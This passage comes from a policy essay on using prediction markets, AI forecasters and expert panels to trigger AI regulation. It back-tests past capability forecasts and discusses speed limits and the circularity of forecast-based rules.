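The contract behind that 13% pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, whereas a trigger needs the probability that AI will reach a dangerous capability. OpenAI could announce AGI early for publicity, or build a dangerous system and say nothing.

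A more objective definition can still miss the danger. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes an early question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defined AGI as a single system that could pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the mathematics SAT, do well on a set of language puzzles and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Judges could check all of these, but a system that passed them all could still be unable to run a research team.

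### Why prices drift from probabilities

Buying a contract ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. At 4% interest, a $1 contract on an event with a 50% chance of happening is worth 48 cents if it pays out in one year, but only 34 cents if it pays out in ten. The discount is small for a 12-month trigger and large for a distant date.

Small probabilities are harder to correct. Someone who bets against a contract priced at 6 cents puts up 94 cents to win 6, a return of 6.4%. Over one year that beats the interest on the same money, but over two years it doesn't, so the price can stay at 6 cents even if everyone knows the event won't happen. Practical obstacles have the same effect. In February 2021, the Polymarket price implied a 6% chance that Donald Trump would be president again by March 31. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* describes an attempt to bet against this that stalled because the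 money still hadn't arrived after two days. An error of 6 points could set off a rule that fires at 5%, though it hardly matters for one that fires at 50%.

For a catastrophe, the price is likely to be too low. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening, and in half of those cases money becomes worthless or the trader is dead. Traders have no reason to care about the 20% of outcomes in which they can't spend their winnings. In the remaining 80%, the contract pays out a quarter of the time, so they will pay only 25 cents. In general, if the probability is p and the payout would be worthless in a share w of disasters, then

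price = p(1 − w) / (1 − pw)

This bias is much smaller for contracts on a capability, because people can usually still spend their winnings when AI reaches it. This difference is a good reason to use markets to forecast capabilities and to get forecasts of harm from people and AI systems that don't bet.

### Thin markets and a proposal to fund them

Few people trade on AI milestones. Polymarket's contract on this question had attracted 504 traders and about $78,000 in total trades by June 2026, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. It had $9,139 of liquidity (money available to trade against), so one fairly wealthy person could have moved the price. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* found that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of trading on Polymarket.

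A clear, near-term AI question does better, though not by much. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows $319,365 in trades. For the most likely range, a Yes contract cost 68.3 cents and a No contract 37.3 cents. One must pay $1, so together they should cost $1 rather than $1.056. The probability could be anywhere from about 63% to 68%, which is precise enough for most triggers, but not for one set to fire at a probability within that range.

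Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) argue in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* that traders avoid thin markets because they can't buy or sell without moving the price, and that their absence keeps the markets thin and the prices uninformative. They propose that AI companies, other large technology companies and philanthropists pay people to offer trades at competitive prices. Traders would still risk their own money, which would give them a reason to research the question.

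They recommend contracts whose outcomes people can verify, based on figures that someone will keep publishing in the same way, that traders can't easily distort, and that are interesting enough to attract bets. US employment statistics meet most of these criteria, and most of the proposal concerns contracts on jobs and wages. They also want contracts on AI benchmarks and capability thresholds, but a contract on a critical capability inside one company is a bad fit because its outcome depends on what that company discloses, and the company might be able to influence the result.

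A prediction market inside an AI company would draw on better information. Abaluck suggests that AI companies give employees money that they must use to trade on forecasts of their company's work. The prices could then reflect what hundreds of engineers know, including those who would never share it in a survey.

Fradkin and colleagues don't know how much funding a useful market needs. Metaculus avoids tying up forecasters' money by awarding scores for accuracy, sometimes with prizes, but it can't guarantee that many people will take part. Only 85 people answered Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), which asked about stopping large training runs for safety reasons before 2026. They put the chance at 2.5%. For now, market prices look more useful as evidence for a panel than as the number that sets off a trigger.

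### AI systems that forecast

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary AI model with extra software that guides it through research. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a system made by FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody will know how good these forecasts were until 2040, but a regulator could afford a new one every day at $8 each.

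The main test of such systems is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others come from data series such as share prices. Accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

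In June 2026, Abaluck used ForecastBench data to compare the best recent models with human forecasts from July 2024. Abaluck chose the best model for each round using only results from earlier rounds, to avoid rewarding luck. These models were about as accurate as the median forecast of the public, but less accurate than superforecasters.

That finding soon looked out of date. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, which can combine models and search for current information, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

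The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on the newer questions. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) identifies a more serious problem with the market questions. Entrants are given the current market price, and none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten it. An AI can therefore score well by staying close to the price, but this strategy would be little help in forecasting a dangerous capability that has no market price.

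Metaculus runs a live contest between people and AI, which avoids comparing AI with old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. In the 2026 contest, four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

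Together, the results suggest that the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but a trigger depends on a different kind of question. Alexander notes that AI forecasters, like human ones, have been too slow to anticipate AI progress, and that people at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. AI forecasters built on the same underlying model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

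### What inside access could add

AI evaluators of the kind Abaluck proposes would have information that public forecasters lack, such as whether a new training method had worked, how an unfinished model was performing and how much computing power the company planned to use. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that this sort of information could matter more for AGI than for most events. The result of a sports match depends partly on chance, but a sufficiently well-informed expert might be able to tell whether AGI is within easy reach.

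Nobody has shown that current AI can use inside information this well, so Abaluck wants to test whether the evaluators beat superforecasters and prediction markets on questions about frequent events. The evaluators would forecast release dates, security incidents, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and how much a new model could speed up the training of another one, an early sign that AI can improve itself.

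Frequent events are necessary because one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose an evaluator gives each of 20 independent events a 10% chance, and 4 happen. Even if every forecast were right, at least 4 would happen about 13% of the time. If 20 out of 100 happen, the corresponding chance is only 0.2%, so the evaluator is almost certainly underestimating the risk. With one forecast of a catastrophe each year, collecting 100 outcomes would take a century.

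The evaluators should make these forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Testing AI on past events is quicker, but *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) considers such tests unreliable because information about the answers often leaks into the research. Even a good record on live questions wouldn't prove that an evaluator can forecast a critical capability, since an AI could predict release dates perfectly by reading the company's calendar. A regulator should give the most weight to questions about what the next model will be able to do, because those are the most relevant.

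### Combining the answers

Suppose five forecasters put the probability of a crossing within 12 months at 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 60%, and the rule fires at 10%. Whether it fires depends on how the regulator combines their answers.

| Method | Result | Does the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18% | Yes |
| Median | 8% | No |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest answers | 9.3% | No |
| Weighted by track record, with the 60% forecaster the most accurate | 24% | Yes |
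| Weighted by track record, with the 60% forecaster the least accurate | 12% | Yes |

In both weighted versions, the most accurate forecaster gets 30% of the weight, the least accurate gets 10%, and the other three get 20% each. The forecaster who answered 2% is the least accurate in the first version and the most accurate in the second.

If the regulator thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability to use in the cost-loss rule. But one person can change the mean a lot. If the highest answer rose from 60% to 95%, the mean would rise to 25%, while the median and the trimmed mean would stay the same. The median is therefore attractive when someone might have a reason to exaggerate, but it is a bad choice if the person who answered 60% is the only one who has seen the company's newest model. Panelists should share their evidence and revise their answers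 before the regulator combines them.

Selecting forecasters by track record can help a lot. In the Metaculus contest, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, while the ten best bots lost by 0.26. Those bots had answered many questions with known outcomes. Few people have a comparable record on AI capabilities, so giving some forecasters much more weight than others would be hard to justify at first.

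The panel's membership also needs to stay stable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that a combined forecast can move just because different people take part. If the forecaster who answered 2% left and the replacement answered 20%, the median would jump from 8% to 15% and the rule would fire, although nobody had changed their mind. When someone leaves, the regulator could have both the departing member and the replacement answer in the same round, to separate the effect of the replacement from the effect of new information.

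Forecasts also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a survey every month but waited nine months to repeat its first question about AI's impact on society. Lifland and colleagues aim to update their forecasts regularly, but one update came late partly because they were busy with other publications. Forecasts made at different times are also hard to compare. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares one AI system's forecasts from June 16 with Metaculus forecasts from August 11. Eight weeks is enough time for a major model release, so a difference between them might only reflect what happened in between. A trigger's forecasters should all answer in the same week, and the rule should specify what happens if they miss an update. For example, the last forecast could expire after two months and a backstop could take over.

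## Checking past AI forecasts against what happened

For years, forecasters have published predictions about AI with specific dates, and many can now be checked. Most are about test scores rather than critical capabilities, but they are the best available evidence on whether a forecast-based trigger would have fired in time.

### How to back-test a trigger

A back-test applies a rule to old forecasts as if the rule had been in force at the time. The tester first fixes the warning horizon H and the firing probability p, because anyone who already knows the outcomes can find values that would have worked. For each forecast, the tester calculates the probability of a crossing within H and finds F, the first date on which that probability reached p. The tester then compares F with the crossing date, T. Given L, the number of months needed to put the safeguards in place, there are four possible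 results.

| Result | What happened |
|---|---|
| In time | T came between L and H months after F |
| Late | T came after F, but less than L months after |
| Early (a false alarm) | T came more than H months after F, or not at all |
| Never (a miss) | AI crossed the threshold before the rule fired |

If H is 12 months and L is 8, as in the earlier budget for outside audits, a rule that fires in January 2025 is late for a crossing in May 2025, in time for one in November 2025 and early for one in 2027.

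Published forecasts rarely fit this scheme neatly. Most forecasters answered only once, so a back-test can often show only whether the rule would have fired on the day they answered. Many predicted what the score would be on a given date, not when it would reach a given level, so the tester has to choose a threshold already knowing the results. The cases below set p at 10% and 50% and use whatever horizon the forecasters were given.

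### Three crossings that forecasters thought were years away

MATH is a test of competition mathematics problems. In August 2021, when the best AI scored 6.9%, a research group launched a contest for professional forecasters to predict the best score for June of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. AI reached 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the date of the first forecast.

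A trigger for 50% on MATH would have missed this crossing at any sensible p, because the result was far out in the tail of the forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later wrote that the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even if the contest's software had let him enter a wider range. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. That forecast gave AI only about a 25% chance of scoring above 50.3% by 2026.

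In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI reached that level in July 2025. Even with a horizon of about three years, a rule with p at 10% would not have fired on either forecast. This result is less damaging to forecast-based triggers than it looks, because a real trigger would have used new forecasts every month until 2025.

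The third case, from biology, is a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The paper itself, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median answer was after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

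The published summaries don't give a 12-month probability, so this estimate assumes a lognormal forecast with a median of 60 months and a log standard deviation of 0.9, the widest in the earlier table. That gives a chance of under 4% that the crossing would happen within 12 months. For the chance to reach 10%, the forecasters' 80% range would have had to run from one year to 25 years. The same experts thought a crossing would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%, so the rule would not have triggered before what they estimated to be a fivefold increase in risk.

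### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The record for 2025 is better. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected fast progress. They predicted several AI test scores for the end of 2025.

A few weeks later, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, extrapolated trends on three of the same tests. They fitted a straight line relating models' release dates to their Elo ratings, which come from people choosing between two chatbots' answers. They then used an S-curve to convert the rating into a test score. They tried this method on 38 existing models, fitting it to older ones and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points when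 they predicted scores directly from release dates.

The outcomes in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Trend forecast for January 2026 | Median survey forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
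| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is the expert level) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both methods gave forecasts that were a little too high on the software test and much too low on the cybersecurity one. On RE-Bench, the survey was almost exactly right, while the trend was far too low, partly because Pimpale and colleagues had results only from models that had been tested without much effort to get their best performance. The projected date depends heavily on that effort. For SWE-bench Verified, they projected a score of 90% in March 2026 with the best available supporting software and in January 2028 with a simple version, so a trigger has to specify which of the two it uses.

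The expert level on RE-Bench makes a good back-test because METR, which created the test, set it in advance. Pimpale and colleagues' best guess for when AI would reach it was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. A lognormal curve fitted to those dates gives about a 20% chance of reaching it within 12 months, so a rule with the threshold p set at 10% would have fired in February 2025. AI reached the expert level by the end of that year, although the model that did so attempted only five of the seven tasks. The lead time was therefore at most about ten months, and eight months of audit work might just have been finished in time.

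A rule with p set at 50% would have missed the same crossing. If nobody had updated the forecast, the 12-month probability would have been only about 43% in December.

The survey also included the closest thing yet to a real forecast trigger. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas during 2025. The median was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. All three rises happened. A trigger set at 50% would have fired for cybersecurity and autonomy but not for CBRN risks, where the danger to human life is most obvious. Many respondents had doubted that AI would give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN weapons.

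The fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. A legal trigger tied to a company's own categories could also become impossible to assess if the company removed one.

### When progress was slower than forecast

In most well-known forecasting failures, AI reached a capability earlier than predicted, so a fair test also needs cases where it did not. The clearest such case is a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models available in summer 2025.

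Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40% for the AI group, and superforecasters were closest, with 16%. The median forecast would have wrongly triggered a rule meant to act when 20% of novices succeed with AI.

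This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to raise its biological risk level in the same year. The trial used earlier models, which may explain the difference. But a company's judgement of its model and an experiment with real beginners could easily give dates years apart for when AI reaches the dangerous capability, so a trigger's designer has to choose which method to use.

AI also fell short of forecasts in two smaller cases. In Steinhardt's contest, it improved more slowly than forecast at recognising images altered to fool it. Both the survey and the fitted trend implied that AI would probably pass 85% on SWE-bench Verified around the end of 2025, but its score was 4 points below that.

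The next table shows how both rules would have performed on nine past events. It doesn't separate "in time" from "late" because most of the crossing dates are known only roughly.

| Event | Forecast probability | Outcome | Rule at 10% | Rule at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH by June 2022 | Well under 10% | Happened | Miss | Miss |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% or 8.6% | Happened | Miss | Miss |
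| Matching the virologists within 12 months | Under 4% (estimated) | Happened | Miss | Miss |
| Expert level on RE-Bench within 12 months | About 20% (estimated) | Happened | Fires | Miss |
| OpenAI's chemical to nuclear risk level rises in 2025 | 30% | Happened | Fires | Miss |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises in 2025 | 60% | Happened | Fires | Fires |
| OpenAI's autonomy risk level rises in 2025 | 65% | Happened | Fires | Fires |
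| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | Over 50% (implied) | Did not happen | False alarm | False alarm |
| 20% of novices complete the laboratory tasks with AI | Over 50% (implied) | Did not happen | False alarm | False alarm |

The rule fires before four of the seven crossings with p at 10%, but before only two with p at 50%, and the number of false alarms is the same. This comparison makes the lower value look better than it is, because the table happens to include no event that forecasters gave a 10–50% chance and that then failed to happen. A larger sample would include many. The nine cases are also not a random sample, since people are more likely to write about forecasts that went badly wrong.

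### Bias, overconfidence, volatility and breaks in trend

These errors have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

Forecasts are biased if they err in the same direction on average. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI outcomes that all occurred, and experts gave them 24.6%. If AI milestones had usually arrived in two thirds of the forecast time, a regulator could shorten new forecasts by a third. With a log standard deviation of 0.6, moving the median from 24 months to 16 raises the chance that AI reaches the dangerous capability within a year from 12% to 32%.

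But a bias can disappear once forecasters notice it. In July 2022, just after the surprise on MATH, Steinhardt made new forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast, so progress was slightly slower than expected. Correcting for the 2021 error would have made that forecast worse. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate technological progress. The tournament's superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

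A forecast is overconfident if its range is too narrow, whatever its midpoint. Two of the four results in Steinhardt's first contest seem to have fallen outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been right and the tests independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside them would have been about 5%. The contest's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which explains some of the error but probably not the MATH result.

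On RE-Bench, the 10% rule fired only because the forecast range was nearly eight years wide. A narrower forecast, with the same median and a log standard deviation of 0.3, would have given about a 2% chance of a crossing within 12 months, and the rule would not have fired.

Volatility is a problem even when each forecast is reasonable. Lifland, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder when the scenario came out in 2025. By the end of that year, the median for the slightly easier Automated Coder milestone was early 2032. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* changed it to mid 2030. A rule based on this one forecast could have come close to firing, become less likely to fire, and come close again in about a year.

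Kokotajlo's revision from late 2029 to mid 2028 came in the same update. Assuming a log standard deviation of 0.6, it raises the chance of an Automated Coder within 12 months from about 1% to 9%, enough to trigger a rule with p at 5%. Part of the change came from Kokotajlo's decision to lower the threshold for an Automated Coder from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at an 80% success rate, rather than from new measurements. At a doubling time of four months, that decision accounts for about six of the roughly 17 months. A regulator should ask forecasters to report changes in their threshold separately from changes in the trend.

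A forecast can also appear to have changed when people compare two different statistics. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complain that several newspapers compared the year the authors had once considered most likely with their new medians. The most likely year can be well before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

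The *AI 2027* scenario has so far proved somewhat too fast. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo calculated that a pace of 75% would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% would put it in early 2028. Reasonable people could disagree by that much about the pace so far, so the forecast will inevitably move somewhat. A rule can limit the effect of this movement by requiring the probability to stay above or below p for a while before anything changes.

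Forecast errors caused by a break in trend are the hardest to correct, because older data contain no sign of the break. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24%, while the best score on RE-Bench barely changed. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their trends were based almost entirely on models built before this kind of reasoning.

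One remedy is to give such a break its own probability. Suppose the existing trend implies a 2% chance of a crossing within 12 months, but there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that would raise it to 60%. The combined probability is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60%, or 7.8%. Past tests give a rough idea of how often breaks happen. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on the language test LAMBADA had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. A forecaster who had counted such cases in 2021 would have given a big jump on MATH more than a tiny chance.

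### When precursor abilities give no warning

A backstop often relies on a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, evaluators might expect AI to find flaws in software before it can carry out a whole cyberattack. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes three ways this can fail.

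The gap between the precursor ability and the dangerous one may be smaller than expected, so that AI gains both between one round of tests and the next. Testing for the precursor more often helps with this, but it gives no extra warning in two other cases. Both abilities may arrive at once because they have the same cause, such as a training method that makes AI more reliable at every step of a long task. Or AI may gain the dangerous ability without the precursor, perhaps because a breakthrough lets it solve the problem in a way that people would not.

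Barnett and Thiergart also give an example of how suddenly a measured ability can change. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When researchers put better supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. If the precursor level had been set at 30% and the danger level at 60%, AI would have passed both at once, without anyone training a new model.

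A backstop can therefore prove that AI has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If AI passes a test, the regulator should act, but if it fails, evaluators may not have found the right way to use it. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can indicate the latest point by which people must act, but can't show that it is safe to wait.

They are just as doubtful about forecasts. Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), points out that few generations of AI models may remain before one is dangerous, which leaves evaluators little chance to build a track record. Practice at forecasting frequent events, as Abaluck proposes, may not make up for this, since skilled forecasters badly misjudged the olympiad and virology results.

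### The case for planning without predictions

The strongest objection to a forecast trigger is that a probability precise enough to write into law could still be nearly uninformative. The evidence for this is especially good for forecasts of harm. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on questions with known answers and their views on existential risk, so a regulator who selected the most accurate forecasters would still not know whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

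Taking the middle of the range wouldn't help much either. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents to estimate the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. With p at 0.5%, some well-qualified forecasters' estimates would trigger the rule and others' would fall far short. The answers moved much closer together after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but agreement doesn't prove that the new figure is accurate.

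*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, published in August 2026, proposes that governments stop planning around the most likely threats. It gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Preparations for influenza did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already test plans against many possible futures without first deciding which is most likely.

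The proposed method starts with a library of scenarios in four areas: loss of control of AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Planners describe each scenario using three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and include all eight combinations so that they don't choose only the scenarios they find plausible. They then list actions a government might need to take, such as shutting down a model already in use. For each scenario, they judge whether the action would apply, whether officials could take it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might cause. Finally, they look for actions useful in many scenarios or indispensable in the worst ones.

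In a pilot, the research team rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities. Most of them would not be usable in time without preparation. International action and the ability to mobilise government institutions ranked near the top under almost every decision rule the team tried, so a government could start on both before settling arguments about probability. The team treats these rankings as tentative because no capability had more than two ratings.

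For preparations that have few downsides and are useful in most futures, this method is better than a forecast trigger. But it doesn't help planners decide when to impose a measure, such as a pause, that has serious downsides if the danger is distant. It has them revisit their plans when events pass agreed signposts, which are level triggers and can give too little warning.

A forecast trigger can be designed to allow for much of the unreliability in forecasts. Wide distributions and a low p would have caught the RE-Bench crossing and the rise in OpenAI's biological risk level, and forecasting capability instead of harm avoids the enormous disagreement about harm. But no practical value of p would have caught every crossing in the back-test. With p at 2%, the rule would have fired for the olympiad, but also for a great many events that never happened. A rule that can impose a pause can't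 tolerate that many false alarms, so it relies on its backstop when forecasters are badly wrong.

### Speed limits

Another option is to limit the speed of development, which needs no forecast of the crossing date. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study this idea mathematically in *Technology Speed Limits*. Their adaptive speed limit caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period. The regulator sets the next cap using what it has learned so far, allowing faster growth after good news and slowing or stopping growth after bad news.

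In the index example, suppose the regulator caps growth at 2 points a month from the start. On the steady path, the cap doesn't slow the company. If a new method would double the speed of progress in month 10, when the index is at 80, the company has to hold back some of the gain, and the index still doesn't reach 100 until month 20. The forecast trigger fired in month 8, so the regulator has 12 months of lead time instead of seven. A company that discovered a way to add 6 points at once would have to spread them over three months.

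Koh and Sanguanmoo's model includes two ways of learning whether a technology is dangerous. People can scale it up and see what happens, which may be irreversible, or they can wait, which delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more eager to go ahead, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology itself, given only what it knows, and makes that the cap:

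ℓ(t) ≤ c(t)

where ℓ(t) is the company's level of technology at time t and c(t) is the cap.

They prove that no other policy has a better worst case across everything the company might know or want. A company that is too keen to move fast will go slower than the cap only if its private information is worrying enough, so society also gains from the delay. If the company wants to go faster, the cap stops it. A second theorem shows that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, every other policy with an equally good worst case is one the regulator could later have a reason to abandon. This matters because officials may be reluctant to enforce an expensive trigger once it fires.

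Even with the theorems, a regulator setting the cap needs to estimate the probability that the technology is harmful and the costs and benefits at each level. The model also assumes that the regulator can observe and control the level. Governments might be able to do that for computing power, but a limit on computing power alone would not have prevented GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%, which happened with no extra training.

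A regulator could also combine the two approaches by using a forecast to decide when to lower the speed limit. If the forecast trigger fired when the index was at 76 and cut the limit from 2 points a month to 1, the index would need at least 24 months to reach 100. As long as the limit held, this would be true even if the forecasters had badly underestimated the pace of progress.

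## Forecasting an event that the rule is meant to prevent

Nobody was going to pause AI development because of the forecasts in those back-tests, so the forecasters could ignore what a regulator might do. Under a working trigger, forecasters have to account for the regulator's response, because the rule changes the chance that AI reaches the dangerous capability.

Suppose AI has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold within 12 months if nobody acts and a 5% chance if the regulator orders a pause, and the rule requires a pause when the forecast is 20% or higher. If forecasters report 20% or more, the regulator orders a pause and the true chance falls to 5%. If they report less than 20%, even because they expect a pause, development continues and the true chance stays at 40%. No forecast they report can therefore match the true chance.

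If the forecasters answer every month and assume that the current policy will continue, they report 40%, then 5% once the pause begins, then 40% again once the regulator lifts it. The pause keeps switching on one month and off the next.

The contradiction doesn't arise in every case. The table keeps the firing probability at 20% and changes the other two numbers.

| Chance of a crossing if nobody acts | Chance if the rule fires | Honest forecast |
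|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | None exists |
| 40% | 25% | 25%, and the rule fires |
| 40% | 40% | 40%, and the rule fires |
| 15% | 2% | 15%, and the rule doesn't fire |
| 10% | 30% | Either 10% or 30% |

The third row describes a measure that doesn't delay the capability, such as better security for model weights. A forecast of capability can trigger such a measure without circularity. A pause does delay the capability, so it can produce the situation in the first row. Forecasts of harm are more prone to circularity, because almost any useful safeguard makes harm less likely.

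In the last row, triggering the rule makes a crossing more likely, perhaps because companies rush to finish their models before the restrictions take effect. A 30% forecast, which triggers the rule, and a 10% forecast, which does not, would then both prove accurate. The regulator's decision therefore depends on which forecast the forecasters happen to expect from one another.

### Central banks that follow private forecasts

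Economists met this problem when they considered letting central banks set policy by other people's inflation forecasts. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, gives a simple version:

inflation = s + u + ε

where s is inflationary pressure that a private forecaster can see and the bank can't, u is the effect of the bank's policy, and ε is unpredictable. The bank sees only the published forecast, f, and pushes against it by setting u = −λf. An honest forecaster allows for this, so f = s − λf, which gives

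f = s / (1 + λ)

To cancel the pressure completely, the bank needs λf to equal s. That requires λ = 1 + λ, which is impossible.

If the pressure is 2 percentage points and the bank offsets the forecast one for one, the forecaster reports 1 point, the bank removes 1 point, and 1 point of inflation remains. With λ at 9, the forecaster reports 0.2 points, the bank removes 1.8 points, and 0.2 points remain. But a mistake of 0.1 points in the forecast now moves inflation by 0.9 points. Woodford objects that such a rule gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy.

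An AI regulator would face the same trade-off if it replaced the on-off trigger with a graded one. Suppose restrictions start when the forecast passes 10% and reach full strength at 30%, and that half-strength restrictions remove half of the 35 points that a pause would. A forecast of about 21% would then be honest, with restrictions at 55% of full strength. To lower the risk to 12%, the rule would have to go from no restrictions to full strength between forecasts of 10% and 12%, and a one-point error in the forecast would change the restrictions by half their full strength.

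In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) studied a fuller model, with prices that adjust slowly and shocks to both supply and demand. If a central bank strictly targets private forecasts, there is typically no rational expectations equilibrium, meaning no set of forecasts that remains correct once everyone responds to it. Policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly, and looser forecast-based rules tend to have many equilibria, as in the table's last row. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy. Bernanke made a related point as a Federal Reserve governor in *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices* (2004), where he said that trying to meet the market's expectations of policy "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors".

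These results assume that forecasters know the rule and fully account for it. Forecasters who didn't consider the regulator would report 40%, and the trigger would work. That might happen the first time, but a rule shouldn't depend on forecasters overlooking it.

### Regulators who act on market prices

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, analyse a bank supervisor who watches the price of a bank's shares. Traders collectively know how healthy the bank is, while the supervisor has only a rough estimate. Intervention raises the bank's value but is costly for the supervisor, who wants to intervene only if the bank is weak.

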